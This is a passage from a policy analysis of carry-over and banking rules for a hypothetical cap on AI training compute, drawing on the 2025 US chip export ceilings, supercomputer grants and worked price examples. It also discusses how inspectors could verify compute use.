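Christoph would rely on random audits and rising penalties instead of monitoring every run. Students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, who also faced random inspections, complied less often when they could save permits. A developer could cheat by splitting a large run into several that each stay below the threshold, a danger Christoph acknowledges. With banking, a developer that did this undetected could save the permits it should have used.

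### Ceilings on installed chips

The US government wrote the most detailed limits on AI compute so far, although they applied only to exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published these limits on 15 January 2025 as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule left 18 close allies largely free to import advanced chips and kept strict controls on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It capped imports by most other countries, including India and Singapore.

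The bureau measured the ceilings in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has a TPP of 15,840 (990 × 16), according to *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA. The standard country ceiling of 790 million TPP therefore equalled about 50,000 H100s.

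MP-IDSA points out that Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which the chip reaches by skipping some calculations, and that using it would halve the number of chips. But the bureau seems to have started from round numbers of H100s at the lower speed, since every company ceiling in the rule is a multiple of 158.25 million TPP, which is 10,000 chips at 15,825 TPP each.

The rule contained both cumulative limits and one that reset each year.

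| Limit | Amount in TPP | Approximate number of H100s | What happened to an unused amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Remained available until the end of 2027 |
| Each approved company in each country | From 633 million in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000 to 320,000 | Remained available in later quarters |
| Small orders by each buyer | 26.9 million per calendar year | 1,700 | Lapsed at the end of the year |

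The bureau defined the country ceiling as the "permitted cumulative installed base for the entire period to and inclusive of 2027". The ceiling of 50,000 H100s covered the whole period and did not renew each year, so a country that installed 10,000 in 2025 could add 40,000 over the following two years.

The company ceilings applied to data-centre operators that had met security conditions and become National Validated End-Users. These ceilings rose over time, and the bureau warned that each figure was a "permitted cumulative installed base during a given quarter, not newly available TPP". Adding up the quarterly figures would therefore greatly overstate what a company could install.

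### Saved room and lost computing

This example shows what an operator could do with unused quota. The figures are in thousands of H100s, and both companies operate in the same country.

| Quarter of 2025 | Ceiling | Installed by a company that fills it at once | Installed by a company that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Second | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Third | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Fourth | 100 | 100 | 100 |

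The second company adds 90,000 chips in the fourth quarter, although the ceiling rises by only 20,000. It can do this because all the room it left unused earlier is still available. The right to install chips therefore carries over in full.

An unused chip quota doesn't carry over as a right to compute. If an H100 running for three months counts as one unit, the first company can do 280,000 units in 2025 and the second only 130,000. In the first quarter of 2026, each company is allowed 120,000 chips. The second can't exceed that limit to make up for the 150,000 units it missed, whereas an emitter with saved allowances can emit more than its later allocation.

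This suited the purpose of the rule. The bureau set the company ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. A ceiling on installed chips preserves that gap however long companies have waited. If the second company had been able to bank its 150,000 unused units and use them in early 2026, it could have run more than twice as many chips as the ceiling allowed in that quarter.

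A company could also free up allocation that it had already used, because chips that it lost, damaged, moved or resold no longer counted towards the ceiling. An operator could therefore install H100s early, sell them when faster chips arrived, and use the same TPP for the replacements. Filling the ceiling early gave it computing in the meantime and only slightly reduced its later flexibility. The rule provided no way to sell unused allocation, so a company that didn't need its full allocation earned nothing from the rest.

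### Who owned the unused room

The country ceiling had a weakness that the company ceilings did not. All buyers without approved status in a country shared the same 50,000 chips, so other buyers could use up what one buyer was saving for later. Suppose company A wants 30,000 chips in 2027, but company B buys 35,000 in 2025. Only 15,000 remain for A. To be sure of getting all 30,000, A would have to buy earlier than it needed to, even though the unused allowance did not expire for another two years.

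The bureau also required each licence application to include a purchase order or similar contract for the actual number of chips, and licences were generally valid for one year. These conditions discouraged companies from hoarding licences but left A without a secure claim on chips it would need in 2027.

A could escape the country's ceiling only by gaining approved status. It would then receive its own ceiling, and its chips would no longer count against the country's, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A's government could also ask for a higher national ceiling, which the bureau could raise by up to 100 per cent in return for security assurances.

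Buyers could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Each buyer had its own limit, which reset every January. A university that ordered 700 chips in 2025 could order 1,700 in 2026, not 2,700. It could instead have ordered 1,700 in December 2025 and stored the extra 1,000 until it needed them. Buyers can easily carry over a right to buy durable goods by buying early and storing them, although stored chips tie up money and become outdated.

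The bureau set no ceilings for the years after 2027 and planned to decide on them in annual reviews. Whether countries kept their unused allowance would have depended on the form of the next ceiling. A country that had installed 30,000 of its 50,000 permitted chips by the end of 2027 would have had 20,000 left. If the bureau then set a cumulative ceiling of 80,000, the country could add 50,000 chips, including the unused 20,000. If the bureau instead allowed 30,000 new chips on top of those already installed, the country would lose the unused 20,000. Governments and companies faced the same kind of uncertainty at the end of 2027 as European companies had at the end of 2007.

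They never had to act on it. Most duties under the rule were to begin on 15 May 2025, but just before then the Trump administration said it would rescind and replace the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formalise the withdrawal in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The Federal Register's entry for the rule, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), lists a planned measure to rescind it.

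Parts of the 2025 rule seem to remain in the regulations. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended a paragraph that the rule had introduced, and a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked on 26 August 2026, still mentions a "per-country TPP allocation". But ceilings that officials do not enforce give buyers no reason to save their allocation or rush to use it. The rule is therefore a useful example of how to write a carry-over provision for chips, but it provides no data on what buyers would do under one.

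### Machine time on research supercomputers

Research supercomputer centres commonly ration computing by granting a project a number of machine hours for a fixed term, often a year. Unused hours usually lapse at the end of the term unless the centre agrees to an extension.

These grants show a physical limit on carrying over computing time. In a hypothetical example, a machine can supply 1,000 hours a year, or 250 a quarter, and the centre has granted all of them. The projects start slowly and use 600 hours in the first nine months. They have 400 left, but the machine can supply only 250 before the year ends. Queues lengthen, and 150 hours lapse even if the machine runs at full capacity.

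If the centre lets projects keep those 150 hours, it can grant only 850 new hours for the next year without promising more than the machine can deliver. The centre cannot store the machine's idle time from spring, so the carried-over hours have to come from somebody else's share, as the replacement allowances would have under the European Commission's condition for Poland.

A cap on AI compute would have the same problem only if developers were already using their chips fully. If the cap kept them below full use, they would have spare capacity to use a banked entitlement later.

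Supercomputer grants also differ from tradable entitlements in that the holder usually can't sell them. Suppose a researcher has one hour of computing time about to lapse and could use it for a calculation worth 1 euro to the project. If the hour can't be sold, it makes sense to run the calculation. If the researcher could sell the hour for 5 euros, selling would be better. Rushes at the end of a grant would therefore tend to overstate the waste under entitlements that expire but can be sold. This difference disappears when there is a general surplus, because the selling price then falls to zero and the researcher again has no reason to skip the calculation.

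Queue times would be hard to translate into prices for a similar reason. They show how many people want the same machine at once, and a centre can shorten them by taking hours back from projects that are unlikely to use them. If an authority had sold entitlements, or let companies trade them, taking them back would deprive the holders of something they had paid for.

### Futures on the price of compute

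Financial exchanges are preparing to let companies hedge against changes in the price of computing. Gupta writes in *AI compute has a governance problem* that three regulated derivatives venues have announced competing products. One of them, CME Group, announced a partnership with the data company Silicon Data on 12 May 2026. Gupta doubts that the rules and oversight for these contracts are keeping up with the plans to launch them.

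A hypothetical start-up expects to rent chips for a million hours next year. It buys futures at 2.10 dollars an hour, which pay it the difference in cash if the rental price is higher. If the price rises to 3 dollars, the start-up pays 3 million dollars for the chips and receives 0.9 million from the futures, so its cost stays at 2.1 million. The exchanges' plans suggest that they expect demand for this kind of protection. The plans are not evidence of how a cap would work, because the contracts concern the ordinary rental price of chips.

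No trader can buy an hour of chip time today and deliver it next year, so compute futures also lack the link between current and futures prices that bankable allowances have. The futures price can therefore be far above or below the current price, depending on how many chips people expect to be available.

If entitlements under a cap could be banked, traders could store them but still could not store chip time. The rental price would include the cost of both, so the start-up's futures would protect it against a rise in either. But the futures would pay out only money, and the start-up, or the company whose chips it rents, would still have to obtain an entitlement to surrender.

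## What each carry-over rule would do under a compute cap

No working compute cap exists to study, so this section compares carry-over rules under a hypothetical one. Governments cap the computing used to train AI models and give each developer a yearly entitlement, which it may use or sell. One unit of entitlement covers 10²² FLOP of training. The developers and prices below are invented, but the estimates of algorithmic progress and the facts about existing chips come from named sources.

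### Chips, chip-hours and entitlements

A developer can stockpile chips, although they age, but it can't stockpile chip-hours. Entitlements last only as long as the carry-over rule allows.

A developer needs chips to use its saved entitlements. If its chips can supply 120 units a year and it receives 100 new units a year, it can use only 20 saved units a year, so a bank of 160 would last eight years. It could use them faster by renting or buying more chips, but developers couldn't all do this at once if the world's chips were already in use.

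Developers can also store the results of computing. A developer whose entitlement is about to expire could use it to generate training data or partly train a model, then finish the work the next year. Ellerman expected European factories to make goods early for the same reason, but data cost little to store compared with goods. Developers could therefore probably get around expiry more easily under a compute cap than factories could in Phase I, although stored results lose value as methods improve.

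### Five years under four rules

A developer receives 100 units a year and uses 60 in each of the first four years. The table shows its bank at the end of each year, after the rule takes effect.

| End of year | Expiry | Free banking | Bank capped at 10 | Whole bank loses half its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 10 | (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 10 | (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 120 | 10 | (30 + 40) / 2 = 35 |
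| 4 | 0 | 160 | 10 | (35 + 40) / 2 = 37.5 |
| Available in year five | 100 | 260 | 110 | 137.5 |

Under the halving rule, this developer's bank can approach 40 units but never exceed that. If the bank held 40 units, the next year's 40 unused units would bring it to 80, and halving would return it to 40. Under free banking, the bank grows for as long as the developer keeps saving.

Four slack years in a row would be unusual at the recent pace of AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a developer that used 60 units in the first year might want 300 in the second. A long surplus would more likely come from too large a first allocation or from developers holding back on purpose.

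### Prices in slack and tight years

Suppose there are ten developers like this one, and they know in advance that year five will be tight. In a slack year, each can use 60 units on projects it values at more than 200 dollars a unit, and has no use for a 61st. In the tight year, one more unit is worth 300 dollars to a developer, minus one dollar for each unit it already uses. The scheme ends after year five, and holders require no return for waiting.

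| Rule | Units used by each developer in year five | Price in slack years (dollars) | Price in the tight year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Bank capped at 10 | 110 | 0 | 190 |
| Half lost each year | 137.5 | 10 in year one, rising to 81 in year four | 162.50 |
| Free banking | 260 | 40 | 40 |

A small cap on banking leaves the slack-year price at zero, because each developer has 40 spare units and can save at most 10. The halving rule keeps the price positive. A unit saved in year four becomes half a unit in year five, which is worth 81 dollars, and a unit saved in year one becomes a sixteenth of a unit by year five.

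Free banking makes the price the same in all five years, much as it did in the two-period carbon example. If developers thought the tight year had only a 50 percent chance of happening, the price under free banking would start at 20 dollars and end at either 40 dollars or zero.

Each developer also uses less in total under expiry, 340 units over the five years compared with 500 under free banking. With free banking, a government could get the same use as under expiry by issuing 68 units a year instead of 100. Each developer would save 8 units a year for four years and have 100 in year five. However, the government would have to know about the slack years in advance to choose that number.

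### What better algorithms do to a saved unit

A saved compute allowance, like a saved carbon allowance, covers the same amount whenever its holder uses it, but as algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. For the models with the most efficient algorithms of their time, they estimate a ninefold fall, with a range of threefold to fortyfold. Much of the uncertainty arises because only three families of models had enough data to measure how capability responds to compute. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

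If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a developer that spends 100 units on a model this year could make an equally capable one next year with about 17. By training now, it gets a year's use of the model but gives up 83 units it could have spent on something else later. If efficiency only doubles, it gives up 50. A power station has no similar reward for waiting, because its saved allowance doesn't cover more emissions as technology improves.

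The reward has limits. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, capability depends on compute and on the quality of algorithms separately:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here b rises as algorithms improve, and k, about 0.168, measures how much capability rises with extra compute. Using 260 units of compute for a run instead of 100 raises capability by 0.168 × ln(2.6), or 0.16 points. Better algorithms raise b equally for both runs, so this difference stays the same.

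That gap equals about half a year of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate, or more than 16 months if efficiency only doubles each year. A large bank therefore gives its holder a longer head start when algorithms improve slowly, provided rivals have access to the same algorithms.

The one-year model by Bornstein and Bedi suggests the opposite, because a company that already performs well in the model gains little from more computing. If its loss halves whenever its computing doubles, a sixfold improvement in algorithms cuts the benefit of one more FLOP to a sixth of what it was. Such a company would want to use its units early.

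Algorithmic progress thus gives developers a reason to hoard quota mainly when they are competing for capabilities that nobody has yet reached. A company that wants a model good enough for a fixed task has no such reason. Research on algorithms also uses compute, so if all developers waited, algorithms would improve more slowly.

### One very large run

The harm from carbon dioxide depends mainly on cumulative emissions, so it matters little whether a company uses 160 saved allowances in one year or over ten. Christoph warns that "compute is not harm". Fifty small training runs may harm no one, while a single run using the same total compute may produce a model with dangerous abilities.

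In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any single training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. They set the ban low because, as they admit, nobody knows at what size training becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

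In the five-year example, 100 units equal 10²⁴ FLOP. If unused units expire, a developer that uses only its own units within one year can't exceed the proposed ban's limit. Under free banking, it can reach 2.6 times that limit in year five, and under the halving rule it can reach 1.375 times.

However, expiry does not limit run size once developers can trade. In a slack year, the other nine developers have 40 spare units each and would sell them for almost nothing before they expire. One developer could buy them all and have 460 units, more than it could save alone in four years of free banking. Under free banking, those 360 extra units would cost at least 14,400 dollars, because the sellers could keep them for year five.

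A run can also exceed the limit by crossing a year-end, since a developer could use 100 units in December and another 100 in January on the same model. Expiry does limit all ten developers together to 1,000 units in any one year, compared with 2,600 in year five under free banking. For a single run, though, the terms for trading allowances and how inspectors count computing across the year-end matter at least as much as the carry-over rule.

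### Few holders, some of them rivals

Far fewer companies would hold compute entitlements than hold EU allowances. Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly, and a single holder could acquire most of the banked entitlements.

Suppose one of the ten developers enters year five with all 1,600 saved units. If it sold freely, the price would be 40 dollars. It would earn the most by selling 900 units at 100 dollars, using a total of 300 itself and leaving 500 unused. If it cared more about holding back its rivals than about revenue, it could sell nothing. The others would then have 100 units each and face the same 200-dollar price as under expiry.

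Rival governments might not trade at all. Suppose states A and B each receive 100 units a year and don't trade with each other. For four years, A uses 60 units a year and banks the other 40, while B uses all 100. In year five, A can legally use 260 units and B only 100. B can't tell whether A was being careful or preparing a surge, so it has reason to save units too, or to leave the agreement before A uses its bank.

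If unused allowances expire, B knows that A may never use more than 100 units in a year. But A uses 40 fewer units than B each year and gets nothing for its restraint, so it has reason to run its chips on anything that might bring a small advantage. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it bans large runs outright, and a country can't earn an exception by having trained less before.

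### The case for expiry

If unused quotas expired, governments that fear a sudden jump in capability could easily calculate the legal maximum by adding up the current year's entitlements, without counting what developers had saved from earlier years. Expiry would also keep errors in the first allocation from carrying over into later periods, as it did after Phase I of the EU scheme.

The errors may be large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the facilities of only 15 per cent, though it searched only for large facilities. A first allocation based on such data would probably be less accurate than the EU's was in 2005.

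However, expiry may prompt developers to use units before the deadline for little benefit. If units 61 to 100 in the example were instead worth 3 dollars each in a slack year, and electricity cost 1 dollar a unit, each developer would use all 100 units every year under expiry. It would use 500 over five years, as many as under free banking, but 160 of them would be worth only 3 dollars each when they could have been worth at least 40 dollars each in year five. A cement works has no reason to fire its kiln without customers, but a developer may gain a little from almost any extra training.

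### The case for free banking

A developer that finds a problem with its safeguards should be able to wait without losing its right to train. In November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic postponed its next flagship model's pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company strengthened the model's safeguards.

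If Anthropic's entitlements had expired at the end of each calendar year, it would have lost whatever it had set aside for the delayed run. If the run needed 50 units, Anthropic could have kept 10 under a bank capped at 10, 25 under the halving rule and all 50 under free banking. Expiry would therefore have pressured the company to start training in December with the safeguards it had.

A government could keep expiry but extend the deadline for developers that delay for safety reasons. It would then have to judge why each developer was late, which free banking does not require, and any developer with unused units would have reason to describe its delay as a safety measure.

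The more serious objection to free banking is that a developer can save allowances by being cautious and later use them for its least cautious run. Free banking protects the developer's right to compute regardless of how it uses that right. It also carries over any surplus created by past errors, whether the government issued too many allowances or a developer underreported its compute use. If the surplus in the example came from over-allocation, free banking would allow each developer 160 extra units that the government never meant to release.

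### The case for a limited bank

Letting developers carry over a small amount of unused quota covers ordinary delays without allowing a large surge. With a carry-over limit of 10 units, a developer that computes at an even rate could make up about five weeks of lost work. Rivals would know that no developer could use more than 110 units from its own account.

The halving rule discourages last-minute use better than a small cap does, because a saved unit keeps some value however many the holder already has. If a unit saved in year four will be worth 81 dollars, no developer will use it on work worth 3 dollars. In year one, a saved unit is worth only 10 dollars, but that is still enough to prevent the waste in the example.

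Either limit is arbitrary, and developers would press governments to loosen it whenever units became scarce. A limit also treats units saved through caution the same as units left over from a generous allocation. The halving rule, for example, cuts the value of both by half. These objections are still weaker than the ones to unlimited banking or full expiry, because a somewhat wrong limit does less harm.

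### Five remedies

Governments could allow unrestricted banking and deal with its dangers separately. The table shows how five remedies would affect the developer that saves 40 units a year.

| Added to free banking | Units available in year five | Largest run from its own units in year five | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 260 | 260 | Total use by each holder in every year |
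| Limit of 100 units per run | 260 | 100 | All computing that contributed to each model |
| Sixfold yearly discount | 108 | 108 | Total use, and how fast algorithms improve |
| At most 50 saved units per holder | 150 | 150 | Total use, and who controls each account |
| Public reports of banks | 260 | 260 | That each reported bank matches actual use |
| Unused units from a two-year pilot expire | 180 | 180 | Total use, and on which side of the pilot's end it took place |

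Of the five rules, only the run limit deals directly with a very large run. The developer can still use 260 units in year five, but must divide them among at least three models. To enforce this, inspectors would need to know which computing belongs to which model. A developer could train a model with 100 units this year and continue training it with 100 more the next. It could also use one model to produce training data for another. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on other models' outputs from their efficiency estimate, because computing done elsewhere might explain part of those models' performance.

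Inspectors would also have to treat linked data centres as one. An American export rule from November 2026 does this for rented chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence if one data centre or several linked ones will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). The rule also formally rescinded the unenforced chip ceilings of January 2025.

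A fixed limit on the compute used in a training run permits more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and would also restrict some AI research. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in about two and a half years to keep capability constant. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At half their rated speed, those chips would need four years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but only 15 days for one of 10²².

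If governments limited capability instead of FLOP, no number of saved units would entitle a developer to train a forbidden model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation to slow the development of the most advanced models. According to UA.News, he would rather bar models that exceed a certain capability level and lack suitable safeguards than cap the compute used to raise capabilities.

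Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, is one candidate for measuring capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends it as a basis for shared safety standards. Mint's *Explained* lists drawbacks that OpenAI concedes in the proposal, including that developers test on different data and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Tenobrus, an employee of the evaluation organisation METR writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the acceleration in AI research.

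### Discounts tied to efficiency

A discount equal to the yearly efficiency gain would stop saved units from becoming more powerful. A unit saved in year one would buy about as much capability in year five as it would have bought at the start. The choice of rate makes a great difference:

| Assumed yearly efficiency gain | Bank at the start of year five | Units available in year five |
|---|---|---|
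| None | 160 | 260 |
| Twofold | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| Sixfold | 8 | 108 |
| Ninefold | 5 | 105 |
| Fiftyfold | 0.8 | 100.8 |

The halving rule is the right discount if efficiency doubles each year, which is the low end of the range in the International AI Safety Report. At the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, discounting for efficiency is almost the same as letting allowances expire. Their full range of estimates would justify anything from free banking to expiry, so the evidence isn't enough to set the rate.

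There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress on which to base a discount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. For very small runs, it finds the gain may have been only twentyfold over the decade, or about 1.35-fold a year. Most of the measured progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. A discount based on the long-run average would be too harsh in years of little progress and too lenient after a breakthrough.

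The discount also reduces the value of saved units but not new ones, even though better algorithms make a new unit in year five just as powerful as a saved one. A government worried about rising capability per FLOP has more reason to reduce everyone's new entitlements than to discount saved units. Inspectors would also have trouble setting the discount, because they would need to know about methods that developers keep secret.

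### Holding limits, public reports and a pilot

A holding limit prevents any one developer from becoming a dominant holder of saved units. If each developer may keep 50, nobody can collect 1,600. But the ten developers together can then save only 500, so the limit also restricts the total bank and can push the slack-year price to zero, as a small carry-over cap does. A limit on saved units alone wouldn't stop a developer from buying 360 current units in a slack year. To prevent that, the limit would have to cover all units a developer holds.

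Inspectors would have to count computing by who uses it, wherever the chips are. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their country's computing supply from chips abroad. A state could also appear to stay within a holding limit while companies it controls hold more units under other names.

Public reports of banks would not reduce the developer's 260 units, but they would allow others to prepare. Governments could issue fewer new units when the bank is large, as the EU does through its reserve. Rival states could calculate the largest possible surge, especially if the reports also showed how many chips each holder had. A bank of 160 units is less alarming if its owner has only enough chips to use 20 of them a year. However, a state that already distrusts its rival may take an accurate report of a large bank as a reason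 to build its own.

Letting only the pilot period's units expire keeps errors in the first allocation from carrying over into later periods. In the example, the developer loses the 80 units it saved in years one and two, keeps those from years three and four, and has 180 in year five. The same thing happened after Phase I, but here governments could announce the rule from the start. Developers would still have reason to use up their units just before the pilot ended, and the rule would not prevent a surge from units saved later.

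### What a saved unit asks of inspectors

A developer that saves a unit is claiming that it did not do some of the computing it was allowed to do. If it uses 90 units in a slack year and reports 60, it gains 30 false units. In the example, these are worth nothing under expiry, because everyone has spare units, but 40 dollars each under free banking. Free banking also keeps the error in the accounts until the developer uses or sells the false units. The laboratory experiments suggest that some participants would under-report if inspections were rare.

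It is easiest for inspectors to confirm that a chip did no training if it was switched off. A chip that answers users' questions is harder to judge, because a developer could report training as inference and bank the entitlement. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by distinguishing training from inference, initially using inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that meters built into chips, and cryptographic proofs of what a chip has trained, are not yet good enough for governments to rely on.

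These checks work only for chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to track new chips, because few companies make them, and to control those in monitored buildings. They consider hidden chips the weakest point. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A developer with 10,000 hidden H100s running at half their rated speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours without any entitlements, saved or new.
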